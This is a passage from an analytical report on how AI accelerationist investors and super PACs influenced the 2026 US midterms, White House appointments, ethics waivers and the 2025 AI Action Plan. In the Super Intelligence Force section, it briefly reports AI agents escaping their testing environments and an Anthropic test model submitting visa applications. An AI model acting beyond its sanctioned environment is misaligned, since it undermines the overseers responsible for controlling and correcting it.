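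*The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $40 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company barred the nonprofit from spending the donation on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the network's super PACs. The ban may matter less than it seems, because if Anthropic pays for an organisation's policy work, other donors can pay for its campaigns.

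Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, spend mainly to defeat candidates they consider too close to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance's supporters, who include technology workers and teachers' unions, worry more about who controls AI than about human extinction.

Groups that favour stronger rules spent $44.4 million on the 2026 races, compared with $27.9 million by the accelerationist side, according to the Transformer figures that Gage uses. These totals make it harder to attribute the accelerationists' influence to their election spending. So does the timing, since their greatest success in Washington came in 2025, before either network had spent much.

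### The campaign against Alex Bores

Both sides spent a large share of their money on a single House primary. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. In October 2025 he entered the Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan.

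Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to Stan. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, while WYSU (2026), a public radio station, puts spending by all AI and technology groups at over $29 million. By July 2026, about a third of Leading the Future's spending on races had gone to opposing Democrats, almost all of it against Bores. It had spent nothing to oppose Republicans.

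Bores came second in June, behind Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could reasonably claim a win, since it beat a prominent regulator while spending roughly half as much as its rival. But Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the district will not have a congressman who wants AI left to the market. Bores said afterwards that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". As the losing candidate he had reason to say so, but many more people had heard of his law by then.

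The other possible gain was deterring state legislators, who might see what happened to Bores and decide not to write AI bills. This effect would not show up in election results, and nobody has measured it. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, said in Fortune (2026) that it was too early to call either side's strategy a success or a failure.

### Innovation Council Action

Leading the Future gives to both parties, but Innovation Council Action, the operation of over $100 million that David Sacks endorsed before the midterms, belongs to Trump's circle. Its public leader is Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, and its stated purpose is to eliminate "red tape" so that Americans can innovate in AI.

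Sacks's connection to Innovation Council was closer than an endorsement. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm*, found a Utah company filing that lists three directors. Two are Mark Woolway, the president of Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded, and Brian Murray, its chief operating officer. The third, Chris Applegate, appears to be a political consultant who manages Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. The filing does not show who paid for the group or whether Sacks directed it, but it makes it hard to believe that the group was independent and merely happened to agree with him.

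The group probably spent far less on congressional races than it had planned. Both trackers put the total for all AI super PACs below $80 million, so unless they missed its spending, the promised $100 million was mostly spent elsewhere or not spent at all.

### What happened in November 2026

After the Bores race, Leading the Future became cautious. It spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Campaign finance observers told him that the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

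The competitive races that AI groups did enter went badly for accelerationists. The table covers the main ones, using figures from Stan, Gage and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*:

| Race | What AI groups spent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $3.2 million to $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,428 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint lost |
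| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, a pro-AI conservative group: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
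| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican); You Can Push Back, an allied group: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) in the primary | Rutinel won |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
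| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

The range for South Carolina comes from different counts of the same campaign. Transformer found the lower figure in federal filings by November 6, and the higher one comes from press reports. White's count is nearly $4.1 million. The final election reports were not due until December.

Leading the Future's overall record looks much better than the results in the table. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu republished an article that counted 25 primary wins among the group's 28 candidates, with two primaries still to come. But win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a group can raise its rate by giving to candidates who are certain to win. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this effect for Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. It won all 74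 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

White found that crypto and AI groups had together put $74.7 million into the losing side of competitive races and $28.3 million into the winning side. Crypto groups spent about $64 million of the losing-side money on the Ohio Senate election, where they failed to stop the Democrat Sherrod Brown. The totals therefore mainly reflect how crypto groups fared and provide very little evidence about AI groups.

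Democrats also flipped more than 40 House seats, which alone could explain most of the results, regardless of which AI group supported each candidate. Gage and White name 17 candidates whom AI groups supported at some stage in the more prominent races, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats. All five Democrats won, and 11 of the 12 Republicans lost. The exception was Ricketts, whose opponent was an independent.

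Public First's record shows the same pattern. The Democrats it supported won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and will represent San Francisco in Congress. The Republicans mostly lost, although the same network supported them for the same reasons. In Florida's 25th District, Public First backed the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat supported by Leading the Future.

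Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. The groups' combined count is 11 because both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Nine of the ten were Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the wave against Republicans. Researchers would need to compare similar candidates of the same party in similar districts, some with AI money behind them and some without. Even this would be difficult, since the groups chose their races partly based on polls.

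Local votes on data centres give better evidence of what the public thought, since the ballots carried no party labels. Accelerationists want far more data centres, but voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat, Annie Andrews, had called her opponent "Data Center Darline". In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many of these people were probably thinking about electricity bills or jobs and had no opinion on rules for frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

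Some of the donors' colleagues had doubts before election day. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* on November 1 that OpenAI was preparing to ask Congress for mandatory safeguards on the most powerful systems. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, called these safeguards "speed limits". Leading the Future, which Greg Brockman had helped fund, finished the campaign with just over $20 million unspent and said it would be back in 2028.

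## How supporters and allies got government posts

When the super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025, investors and their friends already held several of the federal posts that mattered most for AI. They got these posts because they had raised money for Trump, had worked for him before, or knew somebody who was hiring. There is no record that Trump or his staff chose anyone because they supported e/acc.

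### David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan

David Sacks gained influence in Trump's movement after he held a $12 million fundraiser at his San Francisco mansion before the 2024 election, according to SFist (2025). Trump then made him Special Advisor for AI & Crypto, a new post commonly called "czar". The Senate did not vote on his appointment. Sacks could not issue regulations or give orders to an agency, but he could give executives access to the White House and draft policies for Trump to sign.

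Sacks recruited Sriram Krishnan from a16z, which angered part of Trump's base. The dispute was about Krishnan's support for skilled immigration and had little to do with AI (Brady, 2026, *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*).

Krishnan left at the end of June 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, reported that he planned to start an outside institution to keep influencing AI policy. He has since begun raising an AI venture fund of about $500 million, according to The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*. If he does both, he will be advising on rules for companies he invests in.

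### Andreessen as a recruiter

Marc Andreessen helped to fill posts in the new Trump administration, though he took none himself in 2025. In December 2024 he told the journalist Bari Weiss on her podcast that he had spent about half his time since the election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida home. *The Washington Post* reported the following month that he had been quietly recruiting candidates for jobs across the administration.

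Andreessen's recommendations are the most direct route by which an open e/acc supporter could have shaped the government's staff. Recruiters tend to suggest people who think as they do, so a movement's views can spread into government without anyone mentioning the movement. But there is no public list of the people Andreessen recommended. Two of his former colleagues, Krishnan and Scott Kupor, got senior posts, and he would have been an obvious person to ask about both. It is reasonable to guess that he recommended them, but their connection to him doesn't show that he did.

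### Officials with other routes in

Michael Kratsios already had experience in government and the technology industry when the Senate confirmed him as director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in March 2025. He had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, served as the US government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and then joined Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models. In January 2020 he presented draft principles under which federal agencies should not hamper AI with needless regulation. He can't have got the idea from e/acc, which did not exist for another two years.

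Kupor had been with a16z since its founding in 2009. The Senate confirmed him in July 2025 as head of the Office of Personnel Management.

Emil Michael was a senior executive at Uber until 2017. In May 2025 he became under secretary of defence for research and engineering, which makes him the Pentagon's chief technology officer. No e/acc tie is on record for Michael, Kratsios, Kupor, Krishnan or David Friedberg, the *All-In* host who now advises Trump on science.

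The table uses the three steps of closeness: using the label, praising the movement without taking the label, and only favouring similar policies.

| Person | Earlier tie | Post and dates | Formal powers | Closeness to e/acc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Founder of Craft Ventures; *All-In* host; Trump fundraiser | AI and crypto czar, January 2025 to March 2026; co-chair of the science council PCAST | Advice and coordination | Step 3: attacks "doomers" and favours light regulation, but no record of using or praising the label |
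| Sriram Krishnan | a16z partner; organiser of investor group chats | Senior White House adviser on AI until June 2026 | Advice and drafting | Step 3: helped write the AI Action Plan; no e/acc tie on record |
| Michael Kratsios | Official in Trump's first term; Scale AI executive | Science office director since March 2025; PCAST co-chair | Runs the White House science office | Step 3: favoured light regulation by 2020; no e/acc tie on record |
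| Scott Kupor | a16z managing partner | Personnel director since July 2025 | Sets hiring rules for the civil service | Step 3 at most: no e/acc tie on record beyond his former employer |
| Marc Andreessen | Co-founder of a16z | PCAST member since March 2026 | Advice only | Step 1: put the label in his profile and posted "E/acc!" |
| David Friedberg | *All-In* host | PCAST member since March 2026 | Advice only | Step 3: publicly optimistic about AI; no e/acc tie on record |
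| Emil Michael | Uber executive | Under secretary of defence since May 2025 | Directs Pentagon research and technology | Step 3 at most: no e/acc tie on record |
| Jim O'Neill | Science investor | Became deputy health secretary in 2025 | Second in command of the health department; no general authority over AI | Unclear: The New Atlantis lists him among people whose attention e/acc caught |
| Jay Clayton | Lawyer; former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission | Director of national intelligence; AI czar since October 2026 | Oversees the intelligence agencies | None on record |

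Most officials in the table who can sign documents and direct staff came from business or Trump's first administration, where they could have reached the same views on regulation.

### Special government employees

Sacks kept his position at Craft Ventures while he was czar because he was a special government employee. Congress created this category in 1962 so that the government could bring in outside experts for short periods. These experts may serve without pay and keep an outside job and salary, but they should work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 12 months, roughly half the weekdays in a year.

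Senator Elizabeth Warren and other lawmakers questioned whether Sacks was working more days than the law allows, according to CryptoSlate's *Elizabeth Warren raises ethics concerns over White House crypto czar*. They pointed out that the White House had justified the looser rules for such employees by saying that they serve only "on a temporary basis". That justification would fail if he exceeded the limit.

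In March 2026 Sacks said he had "used up" his days, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. An administration official told The Daily Signal that the 130 days had not been consecutive. Neither Sacks nor the official gave a log of dates that outsiders could check.

### What the ethics waivers allowed

Special employees are still covered by the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances. An official with a financial interest in a matter can sell the interest, stay out of the matter or get a waiver. The White House used a provision that permits a waiver if the interest is so small that it is unlikely to affect the integrity of the official's work.

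Sacks received two waivers. White House counsel David Warrington signed the first on March 5, 2025. According to The Lever, it covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry". In ethics law, a matter of general applicability affects a whole class of people or companies, such as a rule for every crypto exchange. A contract or lawsuit that involves one named company does not count. The waiver let Sacks help write rules for the crypto industry while he still had some money in it.

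The second waiver, in June 2025, covered his AI holdings, according to *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*.

Weiss (2025) reports in *U.S. crypto czar’s $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* that Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto-related investments before the first waiver, including at least $85 million of Sacks's own. But Craft kept stakes in some funds that held digital assets, according to NBC New York.

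Outsiders had trouble judging whether the remaining interests were small. In a letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee's website, critics in Congress complained to the Office of Government Ethics that they could not verify the waiver's claims because Sacks's financial disclosure form was not public. Trump had also fired the ethics office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the first waiver.

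### The dispute over Sacks's holdings

A *New York Times* investigation in November 2025 made these technical questions a public dispute. TheWrap reports that the newspaper counted 708 technology investments held by Sacks, including 449 in companies with ties to AI. The newspaper also alleged that he had pushed for policies that could bring chipmakers such as Nvidia up to $200 billion in new sales.

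An article on the progressive news site Common Dreams called on Sacks to resign, arguing that he could hold the job only because special employees are exempt from key disclosure and anti-corruption rules. Kathleen Clark, a law professor at Washington University who specialises in government ethics, said he had received "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance", according to Michigan Public (2025). Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit.

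Sacks denied that he had positioned himself to profit and complained that whenever his side proved one accusation false, the *Times* "pivoted to the next allegation". His spokeswoman told the newspaper that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI investment he should sell, and that the job had cost him money. A White House spokeswoman said he had dealt with any potential conflicts of interest. Dozens of his friends in technology praised him on X, and Fortune (2025) names Sam Altman among his defenders.

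The figure of 449 shows how widely Sacks's interests were spread but not how much he stood to gain. By 2025 a large share of software start-ups used AI in some way, and his public filings did not give the value of his stakes. The $200 billion would have gone to chipmakers, so it is better evidence that he favoured the industry than that he enriched himself. Clark's comparison with a pardon is fair in that a valid waiver protects an official from prosecution for the work it covers. But Congress wrote waivers into the law, so the question is whether Warrington had good grounds to call Sacks's interests insubstantial, which nobody can judge without knowing what his stakes were worth.

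Like Andreessen's investments in AI start-ups, these holdings gave Sacks an ordinary reason to want fast development and few rules, with or without e/acc.

### The president's science council

Sacks gave up the czar's job on March 26, 2026, and said he would work as co-chair of PCAST, according to Reuters. This was confusing at the time because a senior White House adviser had just told Fox Business that Sacks would keep his czar duties (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*). The wording of Trump's January 2025 order may explain the confusion. It names the president's science adviser and the Special Advisor for AI & Crypto as the council's co-chairs (Federal Register, 2025). If the order is read literally, Sacks needed the old title to hold the new seat. By October, however, reporters were calling him the former czar.

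The council can have up to 24 members. Trump named the first 13 apart from the co-chairs on March 25, and White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists them:

- Marc Andreessen of a16z
- Sergey Brin, co-founder of Google
- Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of Oracle
- Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
- Jacob DeWitte of the nuclear company Oklo
- Fred Ehrsam, co-founder of the crypto exchange Coinbase
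- David Friedberg of *All-In*
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- John Martinis, a physicist who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize
- Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems
- Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD
- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta

Martinis is the only council member best known for academic research. Goldman (2026) notes in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump left out Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Nobody from Anthropic was included either, so two of the companies with the strongest AI models have no seat.

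Several PCAST members advise the president on AI while selling AI models, chips or computing services. This is a clear conflict of interest, although governments often accept such conflicts to get expertise. PCAST cannot make rules, and Trump can ignore its advice. A seat gives its holder a recognised reason to talk to the White House, but this probably helped Andreessen and Huang little, since both could already reach Trump's staff.

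Under the same order, the council ends after two years unless Trump extends it, according to the Benton Institute's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology*. The two years end on January 23, 2027.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. Five days earlier, he had signed an order requiring agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Clayton chairs the task force and leads it with Kupor, Emil Michael and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

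The leaders are supposed to coordinate federal work on AI and consult consumers, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks among the other members.

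Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, stresses that the task force has no budget and no authority from Congress. It cannot fine a company or order one to hand over a model. But its leaders have powers from their main jobs. Ferguson's FTC was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Michael can influence which companies the Pentagon works with.

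The task force also has to put into practice a voluntary one-page accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk signed at the White House in late September. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it contains no penalties or timetable.

According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton may let the AI industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. Clayton knows this model from Wall Street, where the industry body FINRA polices brokers under Securities and Exchange Commission supervision. The comparison is imperfect because the law requires most brokers to join such a body, whereas an AI company could stay out.

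The leaders held their first official meeting on October 15 and adopted a charter. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the 120 days began then, which puts the deadline at February 12, 2027. They handed out the first jobs:

- Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, run a working group on the accord.
- Michael is building a system through which AI companies can warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.
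- The president's science advisers are to write a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability".

Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That week the leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". However, according to a White House account of the meeting, they did not discuss new laws or rules.

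Little about the task force's work has become public since October. On December 1, Frances Townsend, a former homeland security adviser to President George W. Bush, published an opinion piece about what it could still do. RealClearPolitics' *White House's New SI Force Should Be Used To Win* (2026) summarises her view that the task force has a chance to strengthen national security, among other things.

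### Who advises Trump on AI now

Clayton, who has the lead, comes from law and financial regulation rather than venture capital, so the investors have lost the top job, at least formally. His task force deals with hacks, biological risks and control of AI models, subjects that e/acc's founders would mostly have called doomerism.

They have kept other posts and their access to the president. Sacks is on the task force and, as Basu reported in September, can speak to the president directly. Kratsios still runs the science office and co-chairs PCAST with Sacks, so he will probably have a say in the risk report whether the council or his own staff writes it. Kupor, the former a16z partner, is one of the task force's four leaders. Trump also takes informal advice by telephone, as Huang's call on the *All-In* stage showed.

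### Other governments

There is little evidence that e/acc supporters have won government posts outside the United States. European entrepreneurs adapted the label as "eu/acc" in 2024, and some of them campaigned for EU-Inc, a single type of company that would be valid across the European Union. In January 2026 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, promised legislation under almost the same name. This is probably the closest anyone using the suffix abroad has come to a policy success, but the reform is about company law, and businesses had wanted something like it for decades. On AI itself, the EU has moved in another direction. In May 2026 it ratified the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which commits its parties to protect human rights and democracy when they use AI.

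## What federal policy took up in 2025

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in 2025 through an executive order, a speech by the vice president, an action plan and several decisions on chip exports. Much of it matched what accelerationists had asked for, especially on regulation and open models. But other groups had asked for many of the same things, and a few policies went against accelerationist ideas. a16z put its requests in writing four months before the action plan, so readers can compare each request with the policy that followed.

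### The repeal of Biden's order

In their July 2024 platform, Republicans promised to repeal Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which they called "dangerous". They said it hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and that they would instead support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

Trump's campaign wrote the platform, and a party committee approved it on July 8, three days after Andreessen and Horowitz published their Little Tech agenda and eight days before they endorsed Trump. The two men almost certainly did not inspire the promise to cancel the order, since Trump had already made it at a rally in Iowa in December 2023. The promise more likely helped win them over.

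Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, ending developers' duty to report their largest training runs. On January 23 he signed a short, mostly procedural replacement, Executive Order 14179. It required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and undo any that stood in the way of American "global AI dominance". The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite its rules on how agencies use and buy AI. The president's science adviser, national security adviser and AI czar had 180 days to write an action plan. David Sacks, the AI czar, therefore had a formal role in the policy from his first week.

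Accelerationists wanted the repeal, as did conservatives who cared little about how fast AI developed. Trump's order also called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". That demand came from conservative complaints about content moderation and diversity programmes, and was repeated in every major AI document of the year.

### Vance's speech in Paris

On February 11 Vice President JD Vance spoke to heads of government and executives at the AI Action Summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. His main points were that American AI should remain the world's standard, that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that AI should be free of ideological bias, and that it should create jobs for American workers. The United States and Britain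 then declined to sign the summit's joint declaration.

One passage in Vance's Paris speech is close to Andreessen's essay of June 2023. Vance warned that when a large incumbent asks for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent. Andreessen had made the same accusation against AI's "bootleggers". But the idea is common in economics, and Vance had run a venture capital fund that Andreessen invested in, so he had many chances to pick it up. Sriram Krishnan travelled to Paris with the US delegation, but there is no public account of who drafted the speech.

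The speech changed no rules. Its main practical effect was probably to show companies what the administration wanted to hear, a month before they sent in their requests for the action plan. OpenAI (2025) quoted Vance in the first paragraph of its submission, directly below a line from Trump's January order.

### Who wrote the AI Action Plan

The White House published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" on July 23. Its named authors are Michael Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, also acting national security adviser. Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan* identifies Dean Ball, then an adviser in the White House science office, as the primary staff drafter. Ball had criticised California's SB 1047 in his newsletter before joining the government. He thanked other agencies for sharpening the text and called the public's comments "essential" in his launch post, Hyperdimensional's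 *America's AI Action Plan*.

By contrast, the AI Now Institute's two directors said in *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation* that "Big Tech interests" had written the plan. The day before the launch, more than 90 organisations, including labour unions and consumer groups, published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Nobody has shown that a company drafted any part of the official plan. However, Ball was describing his own work, and officials usually thank the public for comments whether or not they have used them.

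The 28-page plan contains more than 90 recommended actions. IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis by an association of privacy professionals, notes that the plan has no legal force. Trump made three parts of it binding the same day, in orders that keep "woke" AI out of federal purchases, speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI. None of the three was a specific request in a16z's published summary.

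### The 10,068 comments

The science office had asked the public on February 6 what the plan should contain and accepted comments until March 15. The White House (2025) released more than 10,000 of them in April. IAPP counted 755 from organisations and nearly all the rest from individuals.

For *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) closely read 45 of the comments and had a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, sort all 10,068. They picked the 45 from large technology companies (16), smaller ones (5), venture capital firms (4), industry associations (6), companies outside technology (3), and universities, think tanks and advocacy groups (11). For each of the 10,068 comments, the model recorded who had sent it and chose up to two "worldviews" from a list of six, which included accelerationist, safety advocate and national security hawk. It set aside 485 comments as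 unserious, off-topic or too vague. Of the rest, 16 came from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society".

Venture capital firms, including a16z, were the most hostile to regulation. Carvão and colleagues also classed OpenAI, Meta and Amazon as accelerationist. Microsoft and IBM wanted voluntary standards, and Anthropic was nearly the only one of the companies to put safety first. Most of the industry wanted federal law to override state AI laws, while advocacy groups were more concerned with civil rights and people's ability to challenge AI decisions.

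The "Civil Society" count includes every individual, but also trade associations and companies such as JPMorgan, so it does not measure what campaigners thought. The model's instructions also overlap. They list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but another rule assigns any talk of a global AI race to the hawks. In a trial, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo agreed on about 85% of worldviews, so they applied the instructions similarly, but their classifications could still be wrong. People chose whether to comment, so the collection is not a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, as the researchers call it.

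Their paper dates from June 2025, a month before the plan. IAPP made the comparison afterwards, using the 755 comments from organisations, and sorted the main themes into three groups:

- **In both the comments and the plan:** AI education and retraining, investment in data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and companies.
- **Mostly the administration's own:** the campaign against "woke" AI, the emphasis on export controls and defence, and financial pressure on states with strict AI laws.
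- **Common in the comments but missing from the plan:** copyright, a federal privacy law, and safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

IAPP gives no counts for these themes. It also treats pressure on states as the administration's idea, which is debatable because Google, Meta, OpenAI and several venture capital firms had already asked for federal law to override state rules. The administration added only the method of withholding federal money.

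*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) compared the comments and the plan using topic modelling, a statistical method that groups words that tend to occur together. It concluded that the plan mostly reflects the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals had worried more about what AI would do to their lives, and the plan gave those worries less space. This gives critics of the plan some support, but topic modelling doesn't show what position a text takes on a topic. Comments from a company that wants strict export controls and from one that wants none would count towards the same topic.

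### What a16z asked for and what it got

*a16z’s Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) summarised the firm's submission under three headings. The firm wanted the federal government, not the states, to lead in regulating AI models. It wanted regulators to punish harmful uses of AI and leave model development alone, and it wanted public investment in computing power, data and training. It also asked for support for open models and for a statement that copyright law lets developers train on protected works.

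Open models were the clearest success. Officials promise a "supportive environment" for them in the plan, which AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces without its introduction. One reason they give is that start-ups can adapt open models without depending on a closed provider. This is very close to a16z's reasoning, but IBM, Meta and the internet company Cloudflare had also argued for open models in their comments.

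a16z got more deregulation than it had publicly asked for. The plan contains no licence, compulsory test or reporting duty for developers, and it directs agencies to find and repeal rules that hinder AI. The science office soon asked the public for examples of such rules, and in October EPIC (2025), a privacy group, urged it to withdraw the request. a16z had called for light rules for developers together with firm enforcement of existing laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection. The administration instead decided to review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations and orders and to relax any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

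The plan only partly met the request to override state laws. It directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary funding, and it asks the Federal Communications Commission to check whether those rules interfere with the commission's work. It also recognizes that states may pass "prudent laws". OpenAI had noted in a footnote that overriding state laws would take an act of Congress, so officials could not have granted the request alone.

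a16z also wanted a National AI Competitiveness Institute to give start-ups and researchers computing power, data and evaluation tools. Perault (2025), in *A Policy Blueprint for US Investment in AI Talent and Infrastructure*, set out the idea at more length. The administration did not create the institute. It chose to build on the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that began under Biden, and to encourage a financial market in computing time, so that small companies could avoid long contracts with the big cloud providers.

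The plan does not address copyright. Ohlhausen, Ferris and colleagues point out in *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan* that Trump took the developers' side in his speech at the launch, saying it was "not doable" to pay for everything a model learns from. His remark must have pleased a16z and OpenAI, but it did not change the law. The plan also gave nothing to the individuals who had written in, nearly all of whom, according to IAPP, were worried about AI companies training on copyrighted work.

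### What other groups got

OpenAI's submission overlaps with the plan in more places than a16z's summary does, partly because the submission is much longer. OpenAI asked for exemptions from environmental review for AI infrastructure, quicker government purchases of AI, and tests of Chinese models for hidden dangers, and all three are in the plan in some form. OpenAI also proposed a single point of contact in the Commerce Department for voluntary safety testing, perhaps by "reimagining" the US AI Safety Institute. In June the department renamed that institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the plan gives CAISI much of the work OpenAI had described.

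The energy provisions help power companies as well as AI companies. Officials want to prevent the "premature" closure of power plants, which suits the owners of old coal and gas plants. They favour sources that can run on demand, and name geothermal energy and nuclear fission and fusion. Andreessen's manifesto had also called for fission and fusion. OpenAI also wanted faster permits for solar and wind farms, but the plan does not mention solar or wind, which is consistent with Trump's wider energy policy.

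Conservatives got the provisions on "woke" AI. Agencies may buy large language models only from developers whose systems are "free from top-down ideological bias". The National Institute of Standards and Technology must also remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risk. IAPP found that few organisations had made this a priority. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned in a comment that efforts against ideological bias could stifle experimentation. Government pressure on model outputs is hard to reconcile with e/acc's belief that markets should shape the technology.

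After Trump signed the order on "woke" AI, Sacks wrote on X that he had recommended Chris Rufo, a conservative activist and member of the investors' group chats, as the person to define the word. In this case, the activist was supplying ideas to an investor in government.

The plan would also have the Labor Department study AI's effect on employment and fund rapid retraining for workers whom AI displaces. These measures are closer to Vance's promise to workers than to Andreessen's confidence about employment.

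### Provisions that safety researchers welcomed

Officials wrote in the plan that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". This is a considerable departure from Andreessen's view of AI as a technology like any other. Several recommendations follow from it:

- The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would run a programme on interpretability (the study of how models work inside), on controlling AI systems and on making them harder to attack.
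- CAISI would test frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for the ability to help with cyberattacks or with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.
- Research institutions with federal funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and the government would enforce this rule.
- The Department of Homeland Security would set up a centre through which companies could share warnings about AI security threats.

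These measures are closer to what security-minded groups requested than to what a16z did. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, had asked for ambitious research on AI reliability, tests of American and foreign models, and better enforcement of export controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had wanted a stronger AI Safety Institute and better security at AI laboratories. The exception is the threat-sharing centre, which the venture capital firm True Ventures had proposed in almost the same words.

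In IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan*, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology lists the plan's support for open models, evaluations and security as positives, but calls the plan "unbalanced" because it pressures the states and attempts to regulate the truthfulness of AI.

The plan's safety provisions depend heavily on goodwill and funding. Carvão and colleagues quote Anthropic as saying that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there is evidence of critical national security risks, but the plan leaves testing voluntary. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, warned that the government's capacity to evaluate AI was growing faster than the rules governing it, and wanted Congress to make the arrangements last.

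Goldman (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda hands Silicon Valley the win*, wrote that the worldview of Andreessen's manifesto had "almost entirely displaced" the people who worked on AI ethics and safety under Biden. That fairly describes who was at the launch and what they said there. It describes the text less accurately, because the text kept some of those people's ideas as national security policy. a16z later moved in this direction too. *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which the firm published in December 2025, includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency, neither of which was in its March summary.

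### Chip exports

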